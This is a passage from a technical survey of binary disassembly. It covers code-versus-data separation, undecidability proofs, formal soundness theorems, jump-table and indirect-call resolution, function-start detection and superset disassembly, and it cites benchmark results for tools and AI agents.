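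Uroboros, a tool that turns programs back into assembly code that can be reassembled, checks for similar errors and excludes the code around them. Its developers, Wang, Wang and Wu (2015), reimplemented Zhang and Sekar's method in *Reassembleable Disassembling* and ran it on 244 programs with no reported errors. They concluded that recovering the instructions was no longer a major challenge for ordinary compiled C programs. The lack of reported errors is weak evidence by itself, because PSI's checks missed about two thirds of the errors in Pang and colleagues' test. Stronger evidence is that most of the programs still passed their tests after Uroboros disassembled and reassembled them. However, these were standard utilities and benchmarks written in C for Linux, where data is rarely mixed in with the instructions.

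Schwarz and colleagues' hybrid method runs a linear sweep, checks each function by recursive traversal, and flags the function if the results differ. Their optimiser leaves the flagged function's instructions unchanged. In 18 benchmark programs, the method flagged three or four functions per program, on average less than 0.4% of the total. These included strrchr and mpn_add_n. In many of the programs it also wrongly flagged mpn_cmp, because the recursive pass had disassembled mpn_add_n incorrectly and found a jump there that seemed to land inside one of mpn_cmp's instructions.

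An optimiser can leave a few functions unchanged and lose very little speed, but a tool that translates programs for another processor has to handle every function. The hybrid method also depends on relocation information, which stripped programs usually lack.

### Filling the gaps that recursion leaves

A recursive tool leaves some stretches of bytes unreached, and these include both data and code. UQBT, a program translator from the late 1990s, explored them using what its developers called speculative disassembly. It decoded the bytes as if they were code, marked the results as speculative, and abandoned an attempt when it hit an invalid instruction. On x86 it could then try again from the next byte, but x86 data can easily decode as valid instructions.

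Most of today's tools first search the gaps for byte patterns that commonly begin a function. Ghidra also decodes at addresses it finds stored in the program, which increased the code it recovered by about 4% in Pang and colleagues' tests. But it can mistake other data for an address. In the Xalan benchmark, the bytes 69 00 64 00 spell "id" in a text format that uses two bytes per letter, but Ghidra read them as the address 0x640069 and listed false instructions starting there.

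Angr can also sweep the remaining bytes, though according to its source code it does so only after it has run out of jumps to follow and function patterns to try. It goes to the first unclaimed byte and skips anything that looks like text, as well as runs of zeros and of CC, a byte that compilers often use as padding. A comment in the code then reads "umm now it's probably code", and angr restarts recursive descent from that point.

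In the eight-byte program with the indirect jump, such a sweep would start at offset 2, since E8 looks like neither text nor padding. It would read the same false call as linear sweep and then find the return, so the tool would gain one real instruction and its first false one.

Pang and colleagues measured this trade-off on a large scale by running angr with and without the sweep. On Windows programs compiled for speed, the sweep raised average recall from 90.3% to 99.9%, while average precision fell from 99.96% to 98.66%. Across all their programs, about a fifth of angr's false instructions came from padding and data that the sweep decoded as code.

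Angr's developers have since added more rules to keep the sweep out of data. Under one rule, described on angr's current reference page, the sweep does not decode runs of 64 or more identical bytes. The byte 91 is a valid instruction that swaps two registers, so a long run of it would otherwise pass as code. Nops are exempt because programs do execute them. Angr's guide advises turning off the full sweep for files that mix code and data, but someone analyzing a stripped binary may not know whether it does.

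Binary Ninja uses a sweep more indirectly, scanning the gaps for call instructions and counting how often each target appears. It then runs recursive descent from those targets, starting with the most common. A false call usually has an arbitrary target that no other call shares, so that target ranks low. Real functions that the program calls only once also rank low, and functions it reaches only through pointers aren't counted at all.

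## What has been proved undecidable

Every method and repair described so far goes wrong on some programs. Researchers often explain this with the theorem that no algorithm can separate code from data correctly in every program. The theorem holds if "code" means the bytes that some execution can reach. Its proof rests on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops when it runs on a given input. Alan Turing's work in 1936 established that this question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly for every program.

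### From halting to disassembly

Suppose a perfect classifier could take any binary and any address in it, always finish, and correctly report whether the processor can ever execute the bytes there. We could then use it to solve the halting problem as follows.

1. Take any program P and any input x.
2. Write a binary that contains a simulator, with P and x stored as the simulator's data. The simulator carries out P's steps one at a time.
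3. Add a block of bytes B, for example the single return instruction C3. Make the simulator jump to B when P stops, and make sure nothing else leads there.
4. Ask the classifier whether B is code or data.
5. If the answer is "code", P stops on x. If the answer is "data", P runs forever.

This would work for every P and x, so the perfect classifier cannot exist. Building the binary does not require understanding P, because P is only data that the simulator reads. For the same reason, P cannot jump to B or overwrite it.

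A real disassembler would have little trouble with this binary. The jump to B is direct, so recursive descent follows it and lists the return instruction. If P never stops, the listing contains an instruction that never runs, which rarely matters.

No algorithm can always determine where a computed call leads, or which of two overlapping instructions a program executes. Suppose the simulator pauses after each step of P and calls the address 0x5000 plus a flag, which is 0 while P is running and 1 once it has stopped. The bytes at 0x5000 are B8 01 C3 90 90, from the earlier table of five readings, followed by C3. A call to 0x5000 loads a constant and returns, while a call to 0x5001 adds one register to another, passes two nops and returns. The addition executes only if P stops, which no algorithm can always determine.

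### Where the claim comes from

*A Methodology for Decompilation* (Cifuentes and Gough, 1993) summarises an argument it credits to *An approach to the problem of detranslation of computer programs* (Horspool and Marovac, 1980). Instructions and data look the same in a von Neumann machine's memory, so, according to this summary, an algorithm that separated them would also solve the halting problem. The shared appearance is only part of the reason, because even if every word carried a flag, as in the EDVAC design, a tool could read which words the programmer meant as code but could not determine which of them ever run.

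Cifuentes and Gough also cite the 1980 paper's result on one proposed way to find the instructions, which was to search for the largest number of instruction trees in the file. Horspool and Marovac proved this search NP-complete, so a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Cifuentes and Gough add that on processors where most bytes decode as some instruction, even a completed search would not reveal data stored among the code. They built a decompiler anyway, reasoning that it could recover some programs fully and provide useful information about others.

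*On The Decidability Of Disassembling Binaries* (Engel, Verbeek and Ravindran, 2024) cites seven works for the view that disassembly is undecidable. One of them, Cifuentes's 1994 thesis, extends the claim to programs that never modify themselves. Her example is code that follows a loop and so runs only if the loop ends.

*Differentiating Code from Data in x86 Binaries* (Wartell, Zhou and colleagues, 2011) states the definition behind the claim, that bytes are code exactly when execution can reach them. It says that deciding this "reduces to the halting problem", while *Shingled Graph Disassembly* (Wartell, Zhou and colleagues, 2013) says "reduces from" instead. Reducing a problem to the halting problem shows only that a halting solver could help solve it. This doesn't show that the problem is hard, since adding two numbers can be reduced to the halting problem too. A proof of undecidability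 has to reduce the halting problem to the problem in question, as the construction with B does.

Here, each problem reduces to the other. If a simulator runs a program and stops only when the program reaches B, then asking whether the program reaches B is the same as asking whether the simulator stops. Cifuentes was therefore right to call the two problems equivalent.

The undecidability proof applies equally to a processor on which every instruction is four bytes long. Wartell and colleagues attribute the undecidability to Intel processors allowing instructions to start at any address and programs to compute jump targets. The proof doesn't depend on either feature, though both make mistakes more harmful.

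### What the proof covers

Code can also mean the bytes that a compiler emitted as instructions, and the theorem does not apply to that meaning. Suppose an executable region contains the byte C3, which the program never runs or reads. One programmer may have written an empty function and never called it, while another placed a one-byte constant at the same spot. The two files can be identical, although the correct label is "code" for one and "data" for the other. Even a solver for the halting problem would not help, because the file does not record which label is correct.

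The proof also assumes a machine with unlimited memory. Mark (1993), who signed with only that name, objected to this in the comp.compilers newsgroup post *Re: Decompilers*. He argued that real processors have a finite address space, so the halting problem has "no bearing at all" on working out indirect jumps.

In principle, an algorithm can determine which bytes a program executes on a machine with finite memory. A machine with *n* bits of memory and registers has at most 2ⁿ states. If a program without outside input runs for more than 2ⁿ steps, it has returned to an earlier state and will repeat itself forever, so an algorithm can follow it for that many steps and note every byte it executes. Outside input gives each state several possible successors, but the number of states remains finite.

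That number is far too large for such a search. The 8051, a small microcontroller for which Mark had written a disassembler, has 128 bytes of built-in working memory, which alone can hold about 10³⁰⁸ combinations of values. Mark expected that reasoning about the machine's arithmetic would usually be manageable without such a search. But his own disassemblers missed any code that a program reached only through indirect jumps or by manipulating the stack.

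Determining whether a short program can reach B can also be hard for reasons unrelated to machine code. For example, a program could search for positive whole numbers with aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ and n greater than 2, using numbers as large as memory allows, and jump to B if it finds them. B is unreachable because no such numbers exist, but mathematicians took about 350 years to prove this.

A disassembler that has to run on the same machine as the programs it examines cannot be perfect, even if the machine's memory is finite. For any disassembler that labels every byte as code or data, one can write a program that contains a copy of it. The program runs the copy on its own bytes and looks up the label for one of them, B. If the label is "data", the program jumps to B and executes it. If the label is "code", the program stops without executing B. The label is wrong in both cases, provided the program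 has enough memory to run the copy.

The theorem guarantees that each classifier fails on at least one program, but it does not determine how often a tool fails on ordinary programs. The programs in the proof are artificial, and each must have one fixed P built in. Even a Python interpreter does not raise the problem in this form, because it simulates whatever script a user supplies, and some scripts stop, so its code for handling the end of a script is certainly reachable. Objdump's near-perfect recall on Pang and colleagues' optimised Linux programs is compatible with the theorem.

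The theorem rules out only an algorithm that always gives a definite answer and is never wrong. A disassembler can avoid wrong answers on every program if it is allowed to answer "possibly code".

### When a disassembler counts as sound

Engel and colleagues found that whether disassembly is decidable depends on what the user wants to do with the output.

They model a binary as a map from addresses to bytes, and an assembly program as two maps, one from addresses to instructions and one from addresses to data bytes. Both models record where execution starts and which addresses the program may execute, read or write. The machine runs a binary by fetching bytes from memory and decoding them at every step, but it runs an assembly program by taking each instruction directly from the listing, which never changes.

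Engel and colleagues call a disassembler sound if its output always behaves like its input. They define this as bisimilarity, a standard notion in formal verification. Two programs are bisimilar if they start in matching states and, whenever either takes a step, the other can take a step that leaves their states matching again. This is stricter than requiring the same final result.

In symbols, let α stand for *d*(β, O), the assembly program that a disassembler *d* produces from a binary β with the help of oracles O. Then *d* is sound for assumptions A, requirements R and oracles O if, for every β that satisfies A, the program α satisfies R and the following holds in every execution context Γ:

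TS(α; Γ) ≃ TS(β; Γ)

Here TS is the system of states and steps that a program can go through, and ≃ means bisimilar. The context Γ fixes where the program is in memory and how outside library functions behave. An oracle is a source of correct answers that the disassembler may consult without computing them. Disassembly is decidable for a given choice of A, R and O if a sound disassembler exists.

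Wijayadi and colleagues use "sound" differently, to mean that a listing contains no wrong instructions. Under bisimilarity, a listing can contain thousands of wrong instructions and still be sound, as long as execution never reaches them.

### Five theorems

Engel and colleagues proved five theorems of this kind and checked the proofs with Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies each logical step. In all five cases, the output behaves exactly like the binary. The table lists what else each theorem guarantees.

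| Use case | Assumptions about the binary | Oracle | Further guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging and testing | It never changes its own instructions | None | Instructions and data that share an address agree on the byte there |
| Verification | It never changes its own instructions | Reachable addresses | A set of at most *p* addresses includes every reachable one |
| Model checking and symbolic execution | It never changes its own instructions | Possible steps between instructions | A control-flow graph with at most *p* edges includes every possible step |
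| Patching in place | It never changes its instructions, reads them as data or executes overlapping ones | None | The listing has the same properties, and shared bytes agree |
| Patching that moves code, and decompilation | As for patching in place, and it behaves the same wherever it sits in memory | Possible steps between instructions | As for patching in place, plus a control-flow graph with at most *p* edges and the same behaviour at any location |

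Model checking and symbolic execution examine many possible runs of a program at once, so they need a record of which instructions can follow each instruction. Verification, such as proving that a program never writes past the end of a buffer, needs a list that includes every reachable instruction.

The number *p* measures how precise an oracle is. Without it, an oracle could omit nothing by reporting that execution can go from every address to every other, but that answer would be useless for analysis. For a region of 4,000 bytes, it would list 4,000 reachable addresses and 16 million edges.

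Some of the assumptions are easy to enforce. For example, a program in this model cannot change its own instructions if no memory region is both writable and executable. Other assumptions exclude real software. The glibc routine that jumps past a lock prefix executes overlapping instructions, so the theorem on patching in place does not cover it.

Engel and colleagues also proved that sound disassemblers of these five kinds can be combined. The combined tool keeps an instruction or data byte only where both outputs agree. Since both are sound, they must agree on everything the program executes or reads, so the combination loses only instructions and data that do not affect the program. Combining ordinary disassemblers this way could lose an instruction that the program executes, since one of them may have missed an instruction that the other found.

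### Why a runnable listing needs no oracle

The disassembler used in the debugging theorem decodes the bytes at every address and also keeps every byte as data. At any address execution reaches, the listing therefore has the instruction the processor would decode, so the two programs execute the same instructions. In the halting construction, the listing includes B both as a return instruction and as data, so the disassembler never has to decide whether P stops.

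For example, the full listing of the small program with a data byte at 0x4006 contains both the false subtraction at 0x4006 and the real return at 0x4007. The two instructions share the byte C3, which has the same value in both, as the theorem requires. The computed jump still reaches the return at 0x4007 because nothing has moved.

The argument fails if a program changes its own instructions. If it writes C3, the return instruction, over a nop that it is about to execute, the processor returns while the listing still contains a nop. Letting the assembly program fetch its instructions from memory too would avoid this mismatch, but the definition would then no longer detect mistakes. In an example from Engel and colleagues, the real code saves a register, copies another and calls printf. A wrong listing of the same bytes starts with three bytes of data, followed by an instruction that reads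 from a hardware port. Both listings would count as correct, because the machine would ignore the listing and execute the bytes.

Patching in place needs no oracle either. If the instructions that run never overlap and the program never reads them as data, changing one leaves the others intact. The person making the patch still has to know that the instruction is real, because a listing that decodes from every address also contains false instructions, and overwriting one can damage a real instruction that shares its bytes.

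Verbeek, Naus and Ravindran (2024) describe a similar trade-off: plain disassembly stays extremely close to the original binary but does not allow modifications.

### Why movable code needs one

Suppose someone inserts a three-byte instruction at the start of the small program. The return moves from 0x4007 to 0x400A, but the jump still uses the old address and lands in the wrong place. The jump takes its target from a register, so correcting it requires knowing which values the register can hold. A direct jump would be easy to correct because its target is part of the instruction. If an oracle determines that the register jump always goes to 0x4007, the tool can redirect it to 0x400A.

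In the program with the flag, the tool would have to determine whether the call ever goes to 0x5001, which depends on whether P stops. Engel and colleagues therefore describe disassembly into movable code as undecidable without an oracle.

However, their five theorems show only that an oracle is sufficient. The claim that a tool needs one rests on the older halting argument, which rules out knowing the exact targets in every program but does not rule out a tool that allows for every conceivable target. Huang and colleagues avoid guessing about targets by decoding every offset, which greatly increases size and reduces speed.

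Moving code also requires symbolization, which distinguishes stored addresses from ordinary numbers. Engel and colleagues suggest that this would need another oracle, for pointers, and note that no exact analysis can make this distinction for all programs. They leave that case to future work.

### Where the answers could come from

A compiler is an obvious source for the two oracles, since it selects the instructions and the linker assigns their addresses. DWARF, a common format for debugging information, contains neither. A compiler could add a list of the intended instruction addresses, similar to the record Engel and colleagues attached to stripped programs in their 2026 experiment.

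Such a list is not quite a reachability oracle, because it can omit reachable addresses. If a bug lets a program overwrite a return address on the stack, execution can continue at an address that the compiled code was never meant to reach. The list can still serve as the set of approved targets for control-flow integrity.

The compiler has even less information about computed jumps. It builds the jump tables itself, so it can record their targets. But to list where every return instruction can lead, it would need a list of every possible caller of every function. Callbacks, functions that one part of a program passes to another to call later, can leave those callers undetermined even in the source code.

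With only a stripped binary, finding the reachable instructions and finding the targets of computed jumps become the same task, because a tool must resolve jumps to find more code and analyse that code to resolve other jumps.

### What the instruction set cannot supply

An instruction set is the same for every program, so it does not specify which addresses a particular program reaches, where its computed jumps lead, or which of its numbers serve as addresses. For any given input and surrounding system, the program's bytes and the instruction set determine these facts, but no general algorithm can work them out exactly for every program. A tool has to find them case by case, accept an overestimate, or obtain them from another source.

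A separate problem is that a program's bytes may not determine whether the compiler emitted a byte that never runs as code or data. Only a record from the build can settle whether an unused C3 byte began as a function or a constant. Without that record, a disassembler has to guess from how compilers usually arrange programs.

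## Finding the targets of computed jumps and the starts of functions

No tool can resolve every computed jump, but most come from a few constructs that compilers build in regular ways. In *Long-Range Indirect Control-Flow Prediction in Stripped Binaries via Dual Virtual Hubs*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) recorded where computed transfers went in running programs. Of the source-target pairs they observed, 47.5% were returns, 34.2% calls through pointers, 15.0% jumps through jump tables, and 3.3% indirect tail calls (computed jumps that replace calls).

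Returns cause a disassembler little trouble, because recursive descent already continues at the instruction after each call. To find the targets of computed jumps and calls, a tool has to work out what values a register or memory location can hold.

### Reading a jump table

A switch statement selects one of many cases by number, and compilers often build a jump table for it. *SoK* includes an example from the Gold linker.

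| Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|
| cmp esi, 0x4F | Compare the case number with 79 |
| ja default | If it is larger, go to the default case |
| lea r9, [table] | Put the table's address in r9 |
| mov r8d, esi | Copy the case number to r8 |
| movsxd rax, [r9 + r8*4] | Read the four-byte entry with that number |
| add rax, r9 | Add the table's address to the entry |
| jmp rax | Jump to the result |

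To find the targets, a tool works backwards from the jump, keeping only the instructions that affect rax, a technique called backward slicing. The addition sets rax to the sum of r9 and a number loaded from memory at the address r9 plus four times r8. That address has the usual form of a table lookup, with r9 as the start of the table and r8 as the index. The lea instruction sets r9 to a fixed address, which gives the tool the table's location.

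The tool still needs the table's length. The index is a copy of esi, and execution gets past the first two instructions only if esi is at most 79. Negative numbers are also excluded, because ja treats the comparison as unsigned, which makes a negative number very large. The index therefore runs from 0 to 79. The tool reads 80 entries and adds the table's address to each to get the jump's targets, some of which may be the same.

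Other tables use different layouts. *Datalog Disassembly* (2019) describes one with single-byte entries, each giving the distance from a reference point at 0x47DA93 instead of from the start of the table. A tool has to find the table's start, the reference point and the entry size. If it read four bytes per entry, it would combine four distances into one meaningless number.

### Value-set analysis

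Limiting the index to 0–79 is a simple case of value-set analysis. For each point in a program, this method computes a set of values that each register or memory location might hold. After the ja instruction, the set for esi is 0 to 79, so the load can read only from the table's address plus 0, 4, 8 and so on up to 316. Where two paths meet, the analysis combines the sets from both. A correct analysis includes every value that occurs, though it may also include some that never do.

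Pang and colleagues wrote a small test in which one check rules out any jump-table index above 4 and a later check rules out any below 1. Dyninst and Binary Ninja combined the two checks and got the correct range, 1 to 4. IDA Pro, which recognises jump tables by instruction patterns, got 0 to 4 and so included a false entry for index 0.

A full analysis takes time, so tools limit it. The public version of angr followed a slice back through at most three levels of instruction blocks. When Pang and colleagues raised the limit to ten, angr found the bound for 19.8% more tables. *Efficient Binary-Level Coverage Analysis* (2020) describes a tool that instead runs the sliced instructions in isolation to determine how they behave. The tool also relies on the bounds check being on every path to the jump, because a check that execution can bypass does not guarantee the bound.

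### When the bound is wrong

If the bound on a jump table's size is too low, the tool misses some cases of the switch, along with any code that only those cases reach. If it is too high, the tool reads whatever follows the table as more entries and may start decoding at false targets. Wrong jump tables caused 24% of Dyninst's false instructions in Pang and colleagues' tests.

*Towards Sound Reassembly of Modern x86-64 Binaries* (Kim, Kim and Cha, 2025) gives an example from the Perl interpreter. A jump table of 21 entries starts at 0x1F2F80. Its first entry, AC 77 F3 FF, is the number −0xC8854, and adding the table's address gives 0x12A72C, the address of the instruction right after the jump. An unrelated array follows the last entry, and nothing in the bytes marks where the table ends. If the array's first four bytes, 25 E7 FB FF, are treated as another entry, they give 0x1B16A5, which also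 looks like a valid code address.

The bounds check normally shows how many entries a jump table has, but compilers often omit it when they can determine that the index is always in range. Pang and colleagues found a similar case in the program dwp, where the programmer had declared the default case impossible. The remaining instructions guarantee only that the index fits in one byte, so the table could have up to 256 entries.

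Kim and colleagues let their tool, SURI, overestimate the size of a jump table. It keeps reading entries as long as each one leads to an address inside the current function. SURI stores the enlarged table in a new part of the file, so false entries cannot corrupt the array that follows the original table. The extra targets add code that never runs. SURI rewrote 9,600 test binaries this way, and the results passed the programs' own test suites.

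False targets can do more harm in a tool that uses its control-flow graph to find the bounds of other jump tables. *Parallel Binary Code Analysis* (2020) reports that when Dyninst overestimates the size of a table, it can add false edges that affect its analysis of another jump. Dyninst may then resolve the second jump correctly only if it analyses that jump first.

Some tools try to avoid such errors by rejecting large tables. Radare2 discarded any table with more than 512 entries and missed 2,435 real ones as a result. Ghidra, with a limit of 1,024, missed only 51 for the same reason.

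Across all the programs they tested, Pang and colleagues found that the two commercial tools, IDA Pro and Binary Ninja, recovered 96.5% of jump tables on average, compared with 84.8% for the open-source tools. Precision was 99% for the commercial tools and 93% for the open-source ones. They counted a table as missed only if a tool gave no targets for it, so a wrong or incomplete list lowered precision instead.

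These rates depend on the compiler. Liu and colleagues tested SJA, a jump-table analyser published in 2024, using the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. SJA scored 98.6% on its developers' own data, from version 6 of the LLVM compiler, but 94.8% on programs built with version 19. Liu and colleagues think the score probably fell because newer versions transform switch statements more aggressively, for instance by merging several into one. Their own neural network, ICFlowNet, scored 98.5% on the newer programs, but it was trained on other programs from the same compiler version, so this result does not show how accurate it would be on programs from the next version.

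### Calls through pointers

The instructions that set a jump table's base and index are usually in the same function as the jump, but the code that sets an indirect call's target can be anywhere in the program. In glibc's key_call_socket, for example, the disassembly shows only a call to an address stored in memory where rax points. According to *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025), the program takes this address from a structure, so a tool has to determine what other code stored there. That paper's system uses the source code to find the possible targets, which someone with only the binary cannot do.

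C++ compilers also generate indirect calls for virtual functions, which each class can implement in its own way. An object usually begins with the address of a vtable, a list of its class's functions. To call the third function on the list, a program might run `mov rax, [rdi]` and then `call [rax+16]`. A tool can determine the function's position in the list from these instructions, but not the object's class. To find the class, it has to trace the object back to where the program created it, perhaps several functions earlier.

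Most tools handle only the easy case, where a constant address flows directly into the call. Angr looked for such constants only within the current block and resolved 43 indirect calls in Pang and colleagues' tests. Ghidra follows constants through the whole function and gave targets for 88,078 calls, but only one target for 87,947 of them. One target is enough when a pointer always holds the same address, but Pang and colleagues describe Ghidra's sets of targets as incomplete. IDA Pro gave targets for 15,325 calls, with a single target for all but 58. Those 58 calls go to functions in a fixed table, and IDA Pro resolved them fully.

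A tool can avoid most omissions by accepting many false targets. *B-Side* (2024), which identifies the system calls a program can make, treats every address that the program's reachable code loads as a possible target of every indirect call. Following these targets may uncover code that loads more addresses, so the tool repeats the process. Most binaries load only a few tens of such addresses, but even 40 addresses and 100 indirect calls would produce 4,000 call-target pairs.

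Full value-set analysis could narrow the set of possible targets, but it requires too much computation for large programs, according to *Disa*. BPA, a method that requires less computation, divides memory into blocks, such as one for each local variable, and treats all locations in a block alike. It then tracks which blocks each pointer can refer to. Its accuracy depends on recovering the block boundaries, which compilation erases.

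### Learned predictions and AI agents

Neural networks have raised scores for finding the targets of indirect calls, but the scores depend heavily on the test. *Resolving Indirect Calls in Binary Code via Cross-Reference Augmented Graph Neural Networks* (2025) reported 97.1% precision and 93.3% recall, an F1 score of about 95%. When Liu and colleagues tested this method on their own programs, it scored 90.2%. They had put all programs from the same software package in either the training set or the test set, and removed functions from the test set that also appeared in training. ICFlowNet scored 96.2% under the same rules.

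That score comes from a test with equal numbers of true and false pairs of call and target, but in a real program false pairs vastly outnumber true ones. ICFlowNet's precision and recall imply that it accepted about 3.4% of the false pairs. Liu and colleagues give the example of a call with three observed targets in a program of 1,000 functions, where a compiler's analysis rules out 990 of the functions. At the same error rate, the network would report about 34 of those 990 as targets, along with the three true ones. Liu and colleagues recommend using it to rank candidates or support other analyses, and warn against relying on it alone for control-flow integrity.

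AI agents do better than earlier automated methods on a stricter test. In *ICALL-BENCH*, Yao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave language models 100 stripped binaries and standard inspection tools, but did not let them run the programs. They got the correct answers by running each program on many automatically generated inputs and recording 40,564 call-target pairs. They also added calls whose complete target sets they knew, and decoy functions that no indirect call reaches. An agent passed a program only if it found every recorded target, gave the exact target set for each added call, and never named a decoy.

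Claude Opus 5 passed 81% of the programs and GPT-5.6 Sol 72%, at an average cost of about $12 per program. Three cheaper models passed between 23% and 46%. BinDSA, a recent conventional analyser, passed none and met the requirements at 6.3% of the individual calls. The true success rates may be lower, because an agent could miss a target that the recorded runs never reached.

All five agents did worse on C++ programs than on C programs, partly because the C++ programs tended to have more indirect calls. When all five failed, they had often misidentified where a pointer came from. For example, some recognised a vtable call but chose the vtable of the wrong class. Compiler optimisation made little difference. Internet access didn't reliably help. GPT-5.6 Sol's pass rate fell by 10 percentage points with it, because the model often focused more on source code it found online and less on the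 binary.

### Tail calls and functions that never return

When a function ends by calling another, a compiler can replace the call and the return after it with a jump, so that the called function returns directly to the original caller. This saves time, but the jump, known as a tail call, looks like a jump within a function. A tool that treats a tail call as an ordinary jump may merge two functions and miss the start of the second, and one that mistakes an ordinary jump for a tail call reports a function that doesn't exist. Pang and colleagues counted about 504,000 direct tail calls in their 3,788 binaries, all but seven of which contained at least one.

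To detect tail calls, Radare2 used the distance of the jump, on the assumption that separate functions are further apart. But ordinary jumps in the test programs covered up to about 740,000 bytes, while some tail calls covered very short distances. Ghidra checked whether other functions lie between the jump and its target, which fails when a compiler splits one function into distant pieces. This rule produced more than 70,000 false tail calls. Dyninst and angr checked whether the function had cleaned up its part of the stack before jumping, as it must before a tail call, but their results were often wrong. Across the tools that look for tail calls, recall ranged from 72% to 91% and precision from 67% to 90%.

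Several of these rules depend on knowing where functions start, which the tool must also work out. *Parallel Binary Code Analysis* shows that when two functions jump to the same code, Dyninst can give different function boundaries depending on which function it analyses first.

Functions that never return also make boundaries harder to find, because a tool that treats a call to one as returning continues disassembling into whatever follows the call. When tools marked a function as non-returning, they were almost always right, but they missed many. On optimised Windows programs, IDA Pro found 63% of such functions and Ghidra under 8%, mainly because the tools' lists of non-returning library functions were incomplete.

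A list of names of functions that never return cannot cover every case. The C library function `error` returns or ends the program depending on one of its arguments, so a tool has to examine each call. `_Unwind_Resume`, another library function, contains a return instruction but first changes the return address on the stack, so it never returns to its caller. A tool that looks for a return instruction would misclassify it as a function that does.

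### Where functions start

The target of a direct call is almost always the start of a function. A disassembler needs other evidence to find functions that the program reaches only through pointers or unrecognised tail calls.

Many functions begin with the same few instructions, such as push ebp followed by mov ebp, esp, which set up the function's part of the stack. Pang and colleagues placed a function with this opening in a program that never referred to it, and IDA Pro found the function. When they changed the first instruction to push eax, IDA Pro labelled the function's bytes as data.

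Optimising compilers often omit this opening. Ghidra's patterns matched 42% of functions in unoptimised Linux programs but only 3.5% at the common optimisation level O2. Patterns learned from examples can also miss many functions. ByteWeight, which learns the byte sequences at function starts, found 96% of functions at O2 after Pang and colleagues retrained it on their own benchmark programs. BAP, which uses ByteWeight with patterns learned from other programs, found 58%.

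The table gives average results for finding function starts in Linux programs at O2.

| Tool | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Binary Ninja | 93.8% | 94.6% |
| angr, with linear sweep | 74.7% | 90.5% |
| Ghidra, with exception records | 97.3% | 87.9% |
| Dyninst | 93.9% | 75.3% |
| IDA Pro | 98.5% | 71.5% |
| angr, without linear sweep | 86.4% | 68.1% |
| BAP | 78.6% | 57.6% |
| radare2 | 97.4% | 51.9% |
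| Ghidra, without exception records | 99.4% | 48.5% |

Angr's sweep finds more functions because it treats the start of each newly discovered piece of code as a function start, but many of these pieces are padding or data. On Windows programs at the same level, the sweep raised recall from 67% to 99% and cut precision from 76% to 23%.

The exception records in the table contain instructions for restoring the stack when a C++ program throws an exception, which may force it to abandon several functions that are still running. The rules for 64-bit x86 programs on Linux require compilers to supply these records for every function. The records contain the addresses where functions start, and stripping leaves them in place because the running program may need them.

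Ghidra's function recall at O2 was 87.92% with the records and 48.46% without them. Both tests used the same programs, tool and instruction set, so the records alone enabled Ghidra to find about three quarters of the functions it would otherwise have missed. Instruction recall also rose, from 81% to 95%. In unoptimised programs, function recall rose only from 97.3% to 99.7%, since Ghidra already found nearly every function there by other means. The records are therefore most useful where optimisation has removed the usual patterns. However, some records point into the middle of a function, and these caused nearly all of Ghidra's false function starts.

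Intel's Control-flow Enforcement Technology (CET), a security feature, provides a newer source of evidence. When CET is active, an indirect call or jump normally has to land on an endbr64 instruction, or the processor stops the program. Compilers therefore put this landing pad at the start of functions that a program might call through a pointer. Kim and colleagues examined programs from four Linux distributions and found that 99.9% had CET support built in. SURI treats an address as a function start if it holds a landing pad and an instruction refers to it. *Exploiting Control-flow Enforcement Technology for Sound and Precise Static Binary Disassembly* (2025) describes a tool that starts disassembly only at landing pads.

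Landing pads also limit the possible targets of indirect calls, though they don't show which call goes to which function. They help less with jump tables, because compilers usually give those jumps a notrack prefix, which exempts them from the check. The jump in the Perl example has this prefix, so its 21 targets need no landing pads and a tool still has to work out where the table ends. Windows and macOS programs do not yet widely use CET.

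## Keeping every possible reading of the bytes

A tool that cannot determine where a program's instructions start can decode at every offset and keep all the valid results, a method called superset disassembly. The resulting list includes every real instruction along with many false ones. The tool can turn the whole list into a working program if every computed jump looks up its target in a table at run time.

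Researchers had already decoded instructions at every byte offset to study malware. In *Superset Disassembly*, Bauman, Lin and Hamlen (2018) also linked the decoded instructions into programs that run.

### Eight bytes with a lookup table

Linear sweep and recursive descent both failed on the earlier eight-byte program with an indirect jump. Superset disassembly decodes it from all eight offsets.

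| Offset | Bytes | Result | In the real program? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | FF E0 | jmp rax | Yes |
| 1 | E0 E8 | loopne (a conditional jump) | No |
| 2 | E8 31 C0 FF C0 | call | No |
| 3 | 31 C0 | xor eax, eax | Yes |
| 4 | C0 FF C0 | sar bh, 0xC0 | No |
| 5 | FF C0 | inc eax | Yes |
| 6 | C0 C3 | incomplete instruction | No |
| 7 | C3 | ret | Yes |

Suppose the program starts at address 0x6000 and rax holds 0x6003. The tool puts translated copies of the seven valid instructions elsewhere in memory and builds a table with one entry per original offset. It then replaces `jmp rax` with code that does three things:

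1. Subtract 0x6000 from the value in rax, which gives 3.
2. Read entry 3 of the table, which holds the new address of `xor eax, eax`.
3. Jump to that address.

The tool never has to work out what rax might hold, because the program has already computed the value by the time the lookup happens. This also handles the earlier program that calls 0x5000 or 0x5001 depending on whether another program stops, because the table has an entry for both addresses.

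The tool also does not have to separate code from data. It keeps a copy of the original bytes that the program can read but not execute. A program that uses the byte E8 as a constant therefore still reads the right value.

Symbolization also becomes unnecessary, because stored addresses keep their old values and the new code converts a number only when the program uses it as a jump target. An ordinary number that happens to match an address stays unchanged.

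### Why no real instruction is missing

Huang and colleagues argue that a superset includes every path a program can take on any input. Any instruction the processor executes must begin at some offset in an executable region, and the tool decodes from every such offset. Decoding the same bytes always gives the same instruction, so the tool's result matches the processor's. The tool discards an offset only if decoding fails or gives an instruction reserved for the operating system, and the original program would fail there too.

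The next instruction is also always available. A direct jump contains its target, and the lookup table covers every target that an indirect jump or return could validly use. The translated program can therefore follow the original from its first instruction onwards.

This argument assumes that the bytes do not change. If a program writes new instructions while running, the tool has no translation for them. That rules out self-modifying programs, packed programs (which unpack their own code when they start), and programs with just-in-time compilers, which generate machine code as they run.

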